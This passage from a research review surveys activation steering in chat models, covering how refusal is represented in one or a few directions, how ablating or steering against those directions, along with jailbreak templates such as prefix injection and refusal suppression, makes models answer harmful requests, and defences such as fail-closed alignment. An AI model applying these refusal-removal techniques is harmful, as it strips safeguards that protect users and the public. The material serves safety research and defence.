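Even an accurately estimated vector does nothing useful if the rest of the model doesn't turn it into the intended words. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* proposes a measure of this, called linear accessibility, for prompts whose correct answer is a single token. It takes the activation at some layer ℓ and applies the final normalisation and readout immediately, as if the remaining layers didn't exist. Researchers call this technique the logit lens. Writing W for the readout matrix,

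A(ℓ) = the share of prompts on which the correct token has the highest score in W·Norm(x_ℓ)

If the correct token ranks first on 11 of 44 prompts, A(ℓ) is 0.25. The measure needs no training. It assumes that the readout is roughly linear, so adding v to the activation changes each token's score by about the score that token gets when v is read out alone. If v doesn't favour the target word when read out this way, adding it shouldn't make that word much more likely.

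The prediction failed on an initial set of varied tasks, including arithmetic, capital cities and opposites, where the rank correlation between accessibility and the steering effect was only 0.18. These tasks also differed in their number of possible answers and in their prompt wording, so the author, Jayadev Billa, built 25 controlled families of prompts, each with two possible answers, about 22 prompts per answer and uniform wording. Across 24 of these families, the rank correlation between a family's highest accessibility at any layer and its largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. For naming a continent, peak accessibility was about 0.7, and steering raised the target word's probability by 0.77 in Llama-3.1-8B. For concepts related to odd and even numbers with accessibility below 0.05, steering typically raised the target word's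 probability by less than 0.01.

These correlations partly reflect a group of families with almost no accessibility and almost no steering effect. Among families with accessibility above 0.1, the correlation was still 0.84 to 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen models, but only 0.50 to 0.52 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B. In Pythia and Gemma, the measure is therefore better at identifying families that steering barely affects than at ranking the rest.

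Steering had little effect on some accessible concepts. One odd-or-even family had an accessibility of 0.27 but a steering effect of 0.003, because its vector, when read out, ranked the word "odd" below more than 13,000 other tokens. A gender family had an accessibility of 0.50 and an effect of 0.012. Its vector pointed towards "she", but the model already gave that word a probability of about 0.4. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* suggests that this left little room for improvement, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the probability could still have more than doubled.

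Accessibility can also help with choosing a layer. In Gemma-2-2B, accessibility was zero in layers 0 to 15 for all five of the original tasks, then rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering at the most accessible layer was about as effective as steering at the best layer for four of the tasks, but for geography it had only 0.1% of the best layer's effect. Depth explains some of the success, since both accessibility and steering effects increase towards the end of the model. Across all tasks and layers, the correlation between them was 0.78, or 0.51 after controlling for depth.

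A trained linear probe did not help in choosing a layer to steer. It identified the concept with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including early ones where steering had no effect.

It is less clear how accessibility relates to behaviours such as honesty, which have no single correct token. Steering in the middle layers works for refusal and other behaviours, and Billa explains this by how well the activations separate there, not by the logit lens. Accessibility may mainly predict whether a vector can directly make a particular word more likely. When a vector changes a behaviour by altering what later layers compute, reading it out early with the logit lens could miss most of its effect.

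### Removing the most sensitive directions

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, measured how later layers respond to a steering vector. For each behaviour they chose a target token, such as "I" for refusals that begin "I can't". Let L(v) be the average negative log probability of this token when αv is added to the activation. The steering Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to the entries of v, and it works out as

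H = α² × average over inputs of (JᵀFJ + C)

J and F are the Jacobian and the Fisher information matrix from the section on measurement, evaluated here at the steered activation. C is a term for the curvature of the later layers. If the first term dominates, as Azizi and colleagues expect, H is close to an average of the pullback Fisher metric that Wang and colleagues use in FishBack. The eigenvectors of H with the largest eigenvalues, which the paper calls sharp directions, are then the directions in which the next-token probabilities are most sensitive to change.

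Azizi and colleagues estimated the 15 sharpest directions for sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal at three layers each of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. These directions held 1–5% of the averaged-difference vector's squared norm. When they steered with only the part of the vector that lies in these directions, a token that signals the opposite behaviour became more likely than the target token on 53–100% of inputs, depending on the condition. They describe this as a reversal of the intended behaviour in all 36 conditions.

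The figures don't fully support that description. They measure how often the opposite token was more likely under steering, without subtracting how often it was already more likely before. Random directions also scored between 60% and 86% in most conditions, and the sharp directions scored above 86% in only 17 of the 36, ten of them in Llama. The missing baseline also makes low scores hard to interpret. Steering along the flattest directions scored 0% for sentiment at one layer of Qwen, but if those directions barely affect the output, that may partly be because the opposite token was rarely more likely even without steering. Generated text supports the description better, at least for two of the behaviours. Azizi and colleagues report that steering with the sharp part alone reversed the behaviour in all 9 sentiment conditions and 9 of 10 sycophancy conditions. For refusal at a multiplier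 of 5, however, 70–100% of the outputs were incoherent.

The evidence that removing the sharp part helps is stronger. If v is the steering vector and P is the projection onto the sharp directions, the cleaned vector is v − Pv. Removing 5% of the squared norm leaves a vector 97.5% as long as the original, with a cosine similarity of 0.975 to it. The two vectors have almost the same effect on the first token, but their effects diverge as the model writes more text.

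The quadratic formula for KL divergence shows how such a small edit could matter. Suppose the sharp part holds 2.6% of the squared norm, as it did in one Llama test, and the model is 100 times as sensitive along it as along the rest. The sharp part then contributes 0.026 × 100 = 2.6 to the divergence, in arbitrary units, and the rest contributes 0.974. Removing the sharp part cuts the total by a factor of about 3.7. In the Llama test, the measured divergence fell by a factor of 3 to 4.

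The cleaned vector scored better than the original in all 25 comparisons on generated text. At one layer of Mistral, cleaning raised the score for positive sentiment from 0.67 to 0.97. The original refusal vectors had the opposite of their intended effect, and cleaning corrected this.

| Model | Refusals, unsteered | Original vector | Cleaned vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 36–44% | 88–98% |
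| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 24–52% | 74–76% |

The ranges cover different layers. Each score comes from 50 completions, but these differences are mostly too large to be sampling noise.

Part of the improvement may come from steering less strongly. In the Llama test, the original vector's divergence was about 19, so the steered output was almost unrelated to the model's normal predictions. Applying the same vector more weakly might have avoided much of the damage, but lower strength wouldn't easily explain why refusals rose above the unsteered level. The cleaned vector also beat a reversed version of the original by 23 to 38 percentage points in all four refusal conditions where the original pointed the wrong way.

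Poor estimation could also be part of the problem, because each vector came from only 20 pairs. If those pairs agreed as little as the ones in Braun's least steerable datasets, each vector would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.72 with the true average, according to the table above. Azizi and colleagues instead attribute the problem to sharp directions picking up surface features such as wording. Repeating the experiment with several hundred pairs would show whether the vectors still point the wrong way.

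An attacker can also clean a vector, so the technique doesn't by itself make a model safer. When Azizi and colleagues reversed the vectors to suppress refusals, the cleaned vector got past refusal on 80% of requests in Qwen and 40% in Llama, compared with 68% and 33% for the original. They tested 50 requests on Qwen and 100 on Llama, and neither difference is statistically clear.

### Too weak or too strong

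A well-chosen vector still fails at the wrong strength. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used 1.4 million steered answers to map which strengths work. They combined 150 concepts with 50 ordinary prompts, excluding combinations that already showed the concept without steering. They steered three small models with either an averaged-difference vector at 45 strengths or the weights of a linear probe at 18 strengths. A language model labelled each answer as understeered if the concept was missing, oversteered if the answer no longer addressed the prompt coherently, and successful otherwise. Its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.83).

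As the strength increased, understeering became less common and oversteering more common, and the success rate rose and then fell. The simplified theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues predicts a similar rise and fall in the probabilities of most tokens. The range of useful strengths was narrow for some concepts and wide for others. The best strength also varied between prompts, though less than between concepts. The table gives the overall success rates for averaged-difference vectors.

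| Model | All concepts | Formatting, such as emojis | Kind of statement, such as a warning | Persona or topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19% | 10% | 24% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 22% | 12% | 30% | 27% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 16% | 9% | 21% | 20% |

These rates cover the whole range of strengths, including many far too weak or too strong, so they measure how wide the useful range is more than how many concepts can be steered at all. Formatting was hardest to steer in every model. Fan and colleagues think this is because steering vectors capture surface features less well than abstract ones. Another possible reason is that the method adds the same vector at every token. A formal tone should run through the whole answer, but emojis should appear only occasionally, and steering towards them at every token can make the model write nothing else.

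Probe vectors needed strengths about 20 times as high as averaged-difference vectors in Qwen and Gemma. These strengths multiply vectors of different lengths, and the length of a probe's weight vector depends on how the probe is trained, so the gap doesn't establish the difference in sensitivity that Fan and colleagues infer from it. Comparing the size of each added vector relative to the activations would show whether the models really respond differently to the two kinds of vector.

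To predict the outcome without generating a full answer, Fan and colleagues let the steered model write up to six tokens, then ran the same tokens through the unsteered model. The difference between the two activations at each token and layer is therefore due entirely to steering. From these activations they calculated several quantities:

- how far steering moved the activation;
- the cosine similarity between the steered and unsteered activations;
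- the cosine similarity of the steered activation, and of the change itself, to the steering vector;
- how these figures changed from token to token.

An ensemble of decision trees was trained on these quantities, together with the steering strength and the vector's length, to predict which of the three labels the full answer would get. Its performance was measured by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and weights the three labels equally. For averaged-difference vectors, it scored about 0.8 on concepts seen in training and about 0.72 on 30 new ones. It correctly identified 87–93% of oversteered answers but misclassified 20–37% of successful ones as understeered.

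The first two tokens supplied over 75% of the information the trees used, according to a standard measure of feature importance. The directions of the steered activation and of the change mattered more than the distance moved. This only loosely fits the evidence that direction matters more than length, because the trees also received the steering strength. Strength may carry much of the same information as distance, and either of two overlapping features can receive the higher importance score.

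The predictor is mainly useful for choosing a steering strength. Finlayson and colleagues' adaptive method picks a strength for each token from the shape of the model's response, whereas Fan and colleagues rank all the candidate strengths for a whole answer and try the most promising first. With up to 20 attempts per prompt and concept, Fan and colleagues' method found a successful strength about 98% as often as an exhaustive search did, while generating about 11% as many tokens. It still has to start an answer at every candidate strength and look for early signs of success or failure, so it can't tell from the vector alone whether steering will work.

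## Does a low-dimensional representation of refusal make it fragile?

Refusal is easier to disable when a model represents it along only one or a few directions. Extra directions protect the model only if they are redundant, meaning that it still refuses after losing one of them. Training can create some redundancy, though the evidence comes from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

### One direction or a cone?

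Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied the refusal direction in several chat models. Removing this direction from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing a standard set of 100 harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. One direction in a space of thousands of dimensions was therefore enough to control refusal. A steering vector meant for another purpose can also weaken refusal if it points partly against this direction.

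Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal. "Necessary" here means only that refusal fails without it, which could be true of other directions too. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for others in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Instead of averaging activations, they used optimisation to search for directions with the right effects, and found whole cones of them. If b₁, …, b_N are unit vectors at right angles to one another, the cone contains every vector

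r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λᵢ below 0 and at least one above 0

Every direction in the cone should increase refusals when added and stop them when removed. In two dimensions, the cone is a quarter of the plane. It contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), but not (0.6, −0.8), whose negative second component reduces refusals.

The averaged direction also seems to represent more than refusal. Removing it lowered Gemma 2 9B's TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing an optimised direction lowered the score only to 56.7.

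Two orthogonal directions can still depend on each other. If a later layer writes along b₂ only when its input has a component along b₁, removing b₁ also removes b₂. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore defined a stricter property, representational independence, which requires that intervening on one direction leaves the other unaffected in later layers too. They found several refusal directions with this property.

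Recognising a harmful request also seems to be partly separate from refusing it. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Zhao and colleagues, who found a harmfulness direction at the request and a refusal direction at the tokens after it. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusals) suppressed the refusal, but the activations still marked the request as harmful. A monitor that reads activations might therefore detect such requests.

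### How losing one direction can defeat several

A model can have several refusal directions and still depend on each of them. Suppose a harmful request gives an activation a component of 1 along each of two perpendicular directions, and the model refuses only if the two components add up to more than 1.5. Removing either component lowers the sum to 1, so the model no longer refuses.

| Threshold | Both present (sum 2) | One removed (sum 1) | Both removed (sum 0) |
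|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
| 0.5 | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |

With the higher threshold, each direction passes the test for necessity on its own, so an attacker can choose which one to remove. With the lower threshold, removing one direction leaves the other to produce refusal. The activations are identical in both cases, so we can distinguish the two models only by removing directions and checking the answers, not by measuring the activations' geometry.

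Ordinary chat models look more like the first case. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) removed a single direction from four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The models gave harmful answers to at most 2.5% of harmful requests before the removal and to between 44% and 93% after it, depending on the model and on how the direction was found. Coalson and Hong call such refusal fail-open, by analogy with a lock that opens when it breaks.

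### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that aren't dangerous, such as questions too vague to answer or tasks they can't perform. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven sets of prompts that models decline, including harmful ones. In Gemma-2-9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. The real differences may be larger, because most of the directions were computed by subtracting activations from the same harmless prompts, which makes them more alike.

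Yet adding any of the eleven directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused. As the steering strength increased, the model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of refusal, for example whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing information.

Removing the directions showed the differences between them more clearly. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for harmful requests, refusals of those requests fell sharply, but the models still declined about 30–50% of requests that were, for example, vague or impossible. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven sets reduced refusal more broadly.

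Partial overlap between directions could explain why addition and removal gave such different results. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding a vector of length 10 along one also moves the activation by 5 along the other. But if an activation lies along the second direction, removing the first direction still leaves the activation with 87% of its length.

### How many dimensions does it take to control refusal?

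*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) measures a behaviour's steering dimensionality, which is the smallest number of dimensions, t, that gives reliable control over it. Extra dimensions up to t should make steering better at both adding and removing the behaviour, and further dimensions should make little difference. Answers count as successes only if they are also coherent.

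The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For safety refusals, the researchers compared activations on harmful and harmless requests. For refusal in general contexts, they compared activations on the same harmless question followed by either a refusal or a helpful answer. They used three methods to extract subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions from each kind of difference.

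Safety refusals had a steering dimensionality of 1, meaning that a single direction could both cause and suppress them and extra dimensions added little. More than one direction could do this, so the finding of Arditi and colleagues is compatible with the cones. An intervention needs only one of the many directions that can control safety refusals.

It is less clear how different those directions were. One method used the average difference, and another used the direction that accounts for the most squared length, which is usually close to the average when the differences are similar. The third, principal component analysis, subtracts the average first, so it must produce a different direction. It worked in Qwen but not in Llama, so this study's evidence for distinct directions comes mainly from one small model.

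Refusal was much harder to control when the prompt told the model to decline every request, including harmless ones. Removing even a five-dimensional subspace did not stop Llama from refusing, and it made Qwen's answers incoherent. The directions for safety refusals also did little to suppress this general refusal.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues conclude that general refusal has a richer geometry. They may be right, but the experiment shows only that these particular subspaces failed. With one of the methods, adding dimensions beyond the third hardly helped in Llama, which suggests that the subspace lacked the relevant directions rather than being slightly too small. The activations also came from the end of a finished refusal, so they may reflect the text already written more than the decision to refuse. In addition, a model told to refuse everything is following an instruction that it can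 attend to at every token.

### Stable rank

Counting dimensions treats a direction that holds 90% of a signal the same as one that holds 1%. Stable rank takes the difference into account. For refusal, each row of a matrix M is the activation on one harmful prompt minus the average activation on harmless prompts. The squares of the singular values, σ₁², σ₂² and so on, give the total squared length of the rows along a set of perpendicular directions, with the largest first. The stable rank is

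sr(M) = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

| Singular values | Sum of squares | Stable rank | Squared length lost with the top direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 1, 1, 1 | 103 | 1.03 | 97% |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 100 | 4 | 25% |

Both matrices have four dimensions and almost the same total, but the first is practically one-dimensional. Removing the top direction always removes a share of the total equal to 1 divided by the stable rank. Effective rank, used earlier for Jacobians, shows a similar difference, at 1.18 for the first matrix and 4 for the second.

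Stable rank is closely related to directional agreement, which made steering vectors more reliable in Braun's experiments. If the rows are equally long and the average cosine similarity between two of them is c, their average direction accounts for at least a fraction c of their total squared length, so the stable rank is at most 1/c. For example, it is at most 2 when c is 0.5. A behaviour with high agreement is therefore easy to capture with one vector, whether to add the behaviour or remove it.

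A direction's share of the squared length doesn't measure its influence on the answer, though. In the threshold example, each direction accounted for half the squared length, but removing one stopped refusal in one model and had no effect in the other.

### Do repetitive refusals cause low stable rank?

Refusals in training data often start with the same words, such as "I'm sorry". In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) proposes that this repetition is one reason refusal becomes concentrated in so few directions.

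The argument starts with the loss on the first token of a refusal, −ln p_r, where p_r is the probability the model gives to the correct token r. Let wₖ be the readout's stored vector for token k. The gradient of this loss with respect to the final activation is

g = Σ pₖwₖ − w_r

Training pushes the activation towards w_r. If every refusal starts with the same token, the activations for all harmful prompts are pushed along the same vector, while varying the first token spreads the pushes over several vectors.

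Labunets measures the variety of openings by the stable rank of a matrix with one row per refusal and one column per vocabulary token. An entry is 1 if the refusal starts with that token and 0 otherwise. The singular values are the square roots of the number of refusals starting with each token, so the stable rank is the total number of refusals divided by the number that start with the most common token.

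| First tokens of 80 refusals | Stable rank |
|---|---|
| The same token 80 times | 1 |
| Four tokens, 20 times each | 4 |
| Sixteen tokens, 5 times each | 16 |
| Sixteen tokens, one of them 40 times | 2 |

Adding rare openings therefore achieves little while one opening remains dominant.

This variety affects the middle layers only if it survives the backward pass through the later ones. Labunets proves that multiplying by an invertible matrix changes the stable rank by at most a factor of κ², where κ is the matrix's largest singular value divided by its smallest. This guarantee is weak in practice, because a linear map fitted to the gradients of a real model had a κ of about 15, which allows the stable rank to change by a factor of more than 200 in either direction. But in measurements, the stable rank of the gradients roughly doubled between the last layer and a middle one.

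### Testing the explanation

All of Labunets's experiments used OLMo 2 models with 1 billion parameters. The first experiment compared the model's refusal activations with the changes that one small training step on a refusal would produce. Both had stable ranks of about 1 to 3. The main axis of the changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.56, ignoring sign, with the refusal direction in a middle layer. The remaining directions matched less well. Their overlap in that layer depended more on which prompts the test used than on whether the training text was a refusal. The theory therefore explains the main refusal direction better than the rest of the subspace.

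In the second experiment, Labunets left the model unchanged and chose sets of 80 harmful prompts whose refusals had between 1 and 16 different first tokens. Sets with more variety had a higher stable rank. Removing a single direction led to fewer harmful answers on these sets than on the less varied ones, but refusals fell by only slightly less. Prompts that lead to varied refusals may also differ more in subject, which could raise the stable rank by itself.

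The third experiment controlled for that by keeping the prompts fixed. Labunets took 40 harmless chemistry questions and trained separate copies of the model to refuse them, with refusals that opened with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens in equal proportions. Labunets then compared the first checkpoint of each copy that refused at least 60% of the questions. Copies trained on more varied openings again had a higher stable rank, and their refusals dropped less when the refusal direction was removed. Over the whole training run, the largest drop was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 with 16.

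If those rates cover the 40 training questions, the difference is 22 lost refusals versus 15, which could be partly noise. Resistance to removal also changed during training. The largest drops occurred in a narrow window and later drops were smaller, so the result depends on which checkpoint is tested.

This is reasonable evidence that varied openings make this model more resistant, because Labunets deliberately changed the openings. It is weaker evidence that a higher stable rank causes the resistance, since varied openings could protect refusal in some other way and raise the stable rank as a side effect. A comparison of OLMo's published checkpoints also counts against a simple link between stable rank and resistance. The checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning lost far fewer refusals than later ones, even though its refusal direction and stable rank were much the same.

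Labunets didn't measure whether varied refusals reduce a model's general ability or make it refuse more harmless requests. Labunets also didn't test attacks that remove several directions, which are the obvious response to a defence that spreads refusal over more of them, and doesn't consider varied refusals a complete defence. Still, varying the wording of refusals is easy enough that it would be worth testing in a larger model with actual harmful requests.

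### Training against changed activations

An older idea is to perturb a model's activations during training. Casper and colleagues introduced this in 2024 as latent adversarial training, which searches for the perturbation of limited length that most damages the model's behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite it. A targeted version from the same year searches for perturbations that cause particular harmful behaviours.

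In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that such training concentrated refusal in fewer directions in Llama 2 7B. They compared the standard chat model with two further-trained versions, one trained to withstand perturbed activations and the other to withstand perturbed token embeddings. The table gives the share of variation in the activation differences that lies along the top direction, the stable rank this implies if the shares come directly from the squared singular values, and the refusal rate on 520 harmful prompts after each model's own refusal direction was removed.

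| Version | Share of top direction | Implied stable rank | Refusals left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed embeddings | 44% | 2.3 | 38% |
| Standard chat model | 49% | 2.0 | 20% |
| Perturbed activations | 54% | 1.9 | 17% |

The order of the three versions fits the idea that concentration makes refusal fragile, but three versions of one model are weak evidence. Abbas and colleagues conclude that latent adversarial training made the model more vulnerable to removal of its own refusal direction, but the difference from the standard model is only 3.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The version trained on perturbed embeddings was clearly more robust than both.

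Later methods remove the refusal direction during training. ReFAT, by Yu and colleagues, trains a model to keep refusing while the direction is missing. DeepRefusal, by Xie and colleagues (2025), removes it at random layers and token positions, and also trains the model to return to refusing after it has begun to comply. According to Coalson and Hong, both methods strengthen the existing refusal mechanism without creating a second one.

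### Training several independent refusal pathways

Coalson and Hong set out to build the missing redundancy. They call the goal fail-closed alignment: if part of the refusal mechanism fails, the model should still refuse. Their training repeats three steps, ten times in all:

1. Find a direction that the current model depends on for refusal.
2. Remove it, together with all the directions from earlier rounds, from the activations on harmful prompts.
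3. Train the model to refuse those prompts anyway, while keeping its answers to harmless ones close to the original model's.

The model can't fall back on an old direction in step 3, so it has to learn another way to refuse.

They compared this with latent adversarial training, DeepRefusal, CAT (which trains on perturbed embeddings), and a defence that adds training examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The first column shows the average share of harmful answers over six jailbreaks and five models. The second shows the share of harmful answers after removing one direction, averaged over four of the models and two ways of finding the direction. The third shows the share of harmless requests that the models answered.

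| Defence | Harmful answers: jailbreaks | Harmful answers: one direction removed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 75.4% | 95.4% |
| Recovery examples | 11.1% | 12.1% | 77.8% |
| CAT | 4.5% | 5.5% | 70.5% |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.1% | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 11.8% | 76.9% |
| Fail-closed alignment | 1.6% | 2.5% | 88.5% |

Fail-closed alignment did best in all three columns, except that the undefended models answered more harmless requests. Its lead over latent adversarial training on jailbreaks wasn't quite statistically significant. Its high rate of answering harmless requests may partly reflect the training data, which included 200 prompts from one of the two datasets used to measure that rate. Even so, Gemma 2 9B went from answering 100% of the prompts from that dataset, which sound harmful but aren't, to answering 76%.

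Coalson and Hong's results for latent adversarial training also differ from those of Abbas and colleagues. The training reduced harmful answers after removal from 65% to 5% in Llama 2 7B, but only from 92% to 47% in Gemma 2 2B. Coalson and Hong tested the targeted version and counted harmful answers rather than missing refusals, so the two results don't directly conflict.

### Redundancy and the number of directions

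In a control experiment on Llama 3 8B, two versions of the model had the same number of refusal directions but differed greatly in how well refusal survived when directions were removed. Coalson and Hong trained the second, control version in the same way as the first, except that each round removed only the newest direction, so the model could return to older ones. Both versions ended up with five directions that each noticeably increased refusals when added. But removing all ten directions found during training led to harmful answers that reached 97% in the control version but only 1% in the full one.

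The control version's harmful answers increased steadily as it lost more directions, so having several directions gave it some protection against partial removal. In a separate test on Gemma 2 2B, jailbreaks succeeded about five times as often against the control version as against the full one.

The 1% figure probably makes the full version look safer than it is, because the ten directions came from earlier stages of its training. A direction optimised for the finished model led to harmful answers on 17% of prompts. The last five of the ten original directions were also hardly active on harmful prompts. Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds taught the model to refuse in nonlinear ways that a search for directions can't find.

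### Prompts can exploit the same weakness

A weakness in a few directions matters more because people can exploit it without access to the weights. All six jailbreaks reduced the activations' alignment with the refusal direction in undefended models, by up to 83%. In fail-closed Llama 3 8B, they reduced alignment with the first five directions by 10–58%, and no jailbreak suppressed all of them.

Stronger evidence comes from a version of Gemma 2 9B trained with recovery examples. One jailbreak still succeeded against it 82% of the time and reduced activation along the refusal direction by 96%. When Coalson and Hong restored that activation while the model was answering, the success rate fell to 0%. Adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80%. In this case at least, the jailbreak worked by suppressing the refusal direction.

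Redundancy didn't stop every attack. The same jailbreak still succeeded 21.5% of the time against the fail-closed version of Gemma 2 9B. When an answer began with a compliant phrase, fail-closed Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers more than 80% of the time. The defence also doesn't prevent someone with the weights from retraining the model.

Fail-closed alignment also worked on Granite-4.1-8B, a newer model from IBM, where the jailbreak success rate fell from 46.0% to 1.9%. DeepRefusal lowered the rate slightly further, to 0.7%, but the model then answered only 38% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, compared with 100% under fail-closed alignment. Coalson and Hong didn't test models trained to reason at length before answering, and they think such models may refuse through nonlinear mechanisms that fail-closed alignment doesn't affect.

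## Why can steering for a harmless purpose weaken refusals?

A steering vector meant to change something unrelated to safety, such as the length of answers, can also make a model comply with harmful requests. At ordinary strengths, this seems to happen mainly because the vector pushes activations away from refusal, often along other directions as well as the refusal direction. At very high strengths, even random vectors weaken refusals, which suggests that strong steering disrupts the model's computation more broadly.

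### Random vectors and harmless concepts

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) tested whether steering weakens refusals when the vector wasn't chosen for that purpose. They steered Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Falcon models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on JailbreakBench, a standard set of 100 harmful requests. Some vectors pointed in random directions. Others came from a sparse autoencoder trained on Llama 3.1 8B and represented concepts such as "brand identity". Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful, and counted incoherent text as safe.

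In the first version of *The Rogue Scalpel*, random steering raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model and the request. The revised version gives a lower range of 1–13%. In the first version, the autoencoder's vectors for harmless concepts produced harmful answers 2–4 percentage points more often than random vectors did, but the revised version reports comparable rates. The current evidence therefore doesn't suggest that steering towards a meaningful concept weakens refusals more than adding noise of the same size.

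These perturbations were large. Korznikov and colleagues used relative doses between 0.75 and 2, enough to turn a typical activation by 37 to 63 degrees, and steered nearly every token of the prompt and the answer. The most harmful dose differed between models. On one test request, harmful answers peaked at 4% in Falcon3-7B at a dose of 1, while Llama 3 8B reached 8% at a dose of 2. Higher doses didn't always produce more harmful answers, because the text eventually became incoherent. Steering in late layers had much less effect than steering in early or middle ones.

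Most vectors weakened refusals on only some requests. In the paper's first version, 668 of 1,000 autoencoder vectors led to harmful answers on at least five of the 100 requests, and the most harmful vector did so on 49. In a later version, these figures fell to 353 vectors and 35 requests. The affected requests varied from vector to vector, so a vector that passes a test on a few harmful requests may still be unsafe on others.

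### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested whether steering vectors weaken refusals by pointing partly against the refusal direction. They steered six chat models with averaged-difference vectors for nine behaviours and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. They gave the models JailbreakBench requests, both alone and inside two simple jailbreak templates, prefix injection and refusal suppression.

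Without a template, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With a template, it raised the rate by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50. A vector's purpose was a poor predictor of its effect. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally raised the rate, as one might expect, but a vector for coordinating with other AI systems lowered it.

The vector's angle to the refusal direction was a much better guide. If A(m) is the attack success rate when the vector is multiplied by m, then the effect per unit of multiplier is

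s = (A(1.5) − A(−1.5)) / 3

For each model, Li and colleagues fitted a straight line through the nine behaviours:

s = γ₀ + γ₁ cos(v, r̂) + error

Here v is the steering vector and r̂ is the unit refusal direction. A negative γ₁ means vectors pointing against r̂ raise the attack success rate more. The table gives γ₁, with the correlation in brackets.

| Model | No template | Prefix injection | Refusal suppression |
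|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −22 (−0.82) | 1 (0.15) | −32 (−0.94) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −27 (−0.96) | −125 (−0.92) | −66 (−0.94) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −20 (−0.78) | −181 (−0.95) | −154 (−0.99) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −29 (−0.92) | −193 (−0.94) | −242 (−0.96) |
| Llama 2 7B | −18 (−0.95) | −37 (−0.93) | −54 (−0.97) |
| Gemma 7B | −52 (−0.92) | −82 (−0.93) | −39 (−0.80) |

In Qwen2.5-14B with a prefix-injection template, for example, a vector with a cosine similarity of −0.1 to the refusal direction raised the attack success rate by about 18 percentage points more per unit of steering multiplier than a perpendicular vector did. Without a template, the difference was about 2 points.

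The threshold example from the previous section also suggests why jailbreaks make steering more harmful. With a refusal signal of 2 and a threshold of 1.5, the model still refuses after a vector lowers the signal by 0.3. But if a jailbreak has already lowered the signal to 1.6, the same vector lowers it to 1.3, which is below the threshold.

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to overlap with the refusal direction. In the Qwen models, γ₁ grows with size under both templates but shows no clear trend without a template. The comparison is also imperfect because cosine similarity doesn't account for the steering vector's size relative to the activation, which differs between models when researchers add raw steering vectors. Dividing the steering vector's component along the refusal direction by the activation's norm would give a fairer comparison.

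The overlap also changes how often models refuse harmless requests. In the Qwen models, steering with a vector for a kind of self-awareness, which points strongly against the refusal direction, reduced these false refusals. Steering with a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which points along the refusal direction, made harmful answers rarer but sharply increased false refusals.

### Removing the overlap helps only a little

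Overlap with the refusal direction seems to explain only part of the loss of safety. Li and colleagues used directional ablation to remove this direction from the steering vector, without ablating the model's own refusal signal. In models larger than 3 billion parameters, this typically cut the average change in attack success by only 15–25%. Under prefix injection in Qwen2.5-14B, for example, the average change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

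That is surprisingly little for a predictor with a correlation of −0.95. One explanation, which Li and colleagues also suggest, is that a model has several refusal directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found. If a vector's component along r̂ always came with components along other refusal directions that together had four times as much effect, the cosine similarity with r̂ would predict the harm perfectly, but removing r̂ would prevent only a fifth of it. Later layers might also recreate the removed component from what is left of the vector.

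Steering can also make a model less likely to begin its answer with a refusal. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports this effect for vectors that promote following instructions or writing in JSON. The vectors also moved harmful prompts' activations closer to those of harmless prompts, and jailbreaks became more successful. An answer in JSON normally starts with a bracket, so the JSON vector probably makes openings such as "I'm sorry" less likely by making a bracket more likely.

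### Do the two explanations conflict?

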